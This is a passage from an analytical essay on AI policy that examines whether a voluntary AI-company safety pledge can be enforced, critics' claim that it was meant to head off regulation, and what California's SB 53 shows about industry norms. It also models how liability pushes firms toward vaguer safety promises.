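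Enforcing a pledge depends on it being specific enough to break. The FTC could probably act if a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor. It would have much more trouble proving that the company's controls weren't "robust". Cato asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also worries that, without defined limits, the executive branch could impose sanctions with little justification. The government can thus enforce a vague pledge selectively, depending on which companies it likes.

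Cato also discusses a new company that never signed. It suggests that if the four layers became standard practice in the industry, courts might come to treat them as a kind of legal custom. Courts already consider an industry's usual practices when deciding whether a company was negligent. A non-signatory without an external auditor might then have to explain to a judge why it lacked a safeguard that all its rivals had. This legal consequence would come more from the norm than from the pledge, and it could take years of litigation to establish.

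Critics say the companies gave up very little. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The radio station WBOI reported that some of the promised steps were not new. But the second layer could require some companies to create something new, since seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 got zero for internal audit.

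The more serious charge is that the Accord exists to prevent a law. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, summarised it as "We agree not to be regulated", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. A pledge could forestall regulation by giving legislators a reason to wait, but this would also weaken a company's incentive to keep the pledge. In the compliance model, Birch's L of 2 came from a 10% chance of regulation that would cost it 20. If the pledge made Congress lose interest and the chance fell to 2%, L would fall to 0.4. With R at 4, the total would be 4.4, less than the cost of 5, and Birch would stop testing.

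Some evidence supports this charge. Before the meeting the companies had been calling for slower development, and Amodei had said the best way to slow it was to regulate every American frontier developer, with mandatory transparency and outside audits. The Accord contains nothing about pace. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said afterwards that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". However, Trump already opposed new rules, so Washington might not have passed a law anyway. California still sued one of the Accord's signatories seven weeks later.

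At least one AI company has asked for regulation. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, a plan it called "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation or make smaller rivals bear the same costs. A federal law could also replace stricter state laws, depending on how Congress wrote it.

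Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that support new regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, Mint reports. This is awkward for the Accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. Antitrust law limited how far chemical companies could enforce Responsible Care against one another, and it could also deter AI companies from punishing a member that broke the Accord.

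### What it means when a promise becomes law

SB 53 doesn't prove that publishing a safety framework had become a norm, although legislators are more likely to require something that most leading companies already do. The law also doesn't show that the norm was weak or absent, because even strong norms can need laws. Nearly everyone accepts the norm against theft, but every country also has a law against it because a few people steal anyway.

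A law's content is better evidence of existing norms than the fact that it passed. California rejected the bill that would have imposed new safety and testing obligations and accepted the one that required companies to publish frameworks and follow them. This suggests that publishing frameworks had become fairly uncontroversial, at least among people who could block a bill, but that there was no similar agreement on what the frameworks should require. The law also included penalties, and legislators had no reason to make companies follow their own frameworks if they trusted them to do so anyway. By 2025, publishing frameworks was probably close to a norm, while the promise to follow them was probably too weak to rely on without legal enforcement.

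OpenAI's request in August came after a major failure, when assurances about careful testing had become hard to believe. It is therefore better evidence that voluntary promises were insufficient than that the industry had settled on a standard.

Once a law is in force, it is also harder to tell whether a norm exists. Before 2026, a large developer that published a framework in California might have done so because it felt obliged to, but now the law requires it to publish one either way. To find a norm, we would have to look at conduct the law doesn't require, such as publishing more than the minimum, or at companies the law doesn't cover. It would be good evidence of a norm if developers below SB 53's revenue threshold also felt obliged to publish frameworks.

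A law can also strengthen a norm, because each company can expect its rivals to publish a framework and follow it. That expectation may matter more than the fine to Bicchieri's conditional followers, who comply only if they expect enough others to.

### Whether fear of liability makes companies promise less

Lawyers generally advise companies not to promise more than they have to, and deception law gives them good reason. It penalizes a company for breaking a specific promise but not for staying silent. Suppose a company can publish a strict policy, worth 8 in good publicity and trust, or a vague one, worth 6. It expects a 20% chance of accidentally breaking the strict policy. If there is no penalty for a breach, it publishes the strict policy. If the penalty is 15, the strict policy is worth only 8 − (0.2 × 15) = 5, so it publishes the vague one.

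Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks create the same incentive. SB 53 reduces it somewhat, because a developer doesn't break the rule on misleading statements if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. A more reliable remedy is for the law to set minimum content. If every company had to name the tests it runs and the results that would stop a release, Alder couldn't choose the vague policy, and its rivals couldn't gain an advantage by being vaguer.

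There is little direct evidence that AI companies have promised less because of liability. Lawyers seem to have chosen the words "believe" and "should" in the Accord, but the signatories may have been unable to agree on anything firmer in time for the meeting. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave competition as its main reason.

Anthropic, however, has separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. The company can therefore state ambitions in the policy without automatically risking a fine under SB 53 if it falls short, but readers can't assume that California will enforce the policy's promises. The separation protects Anthropic less when the policy describes what the company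 is already doing, because a false description could still be deceptive.
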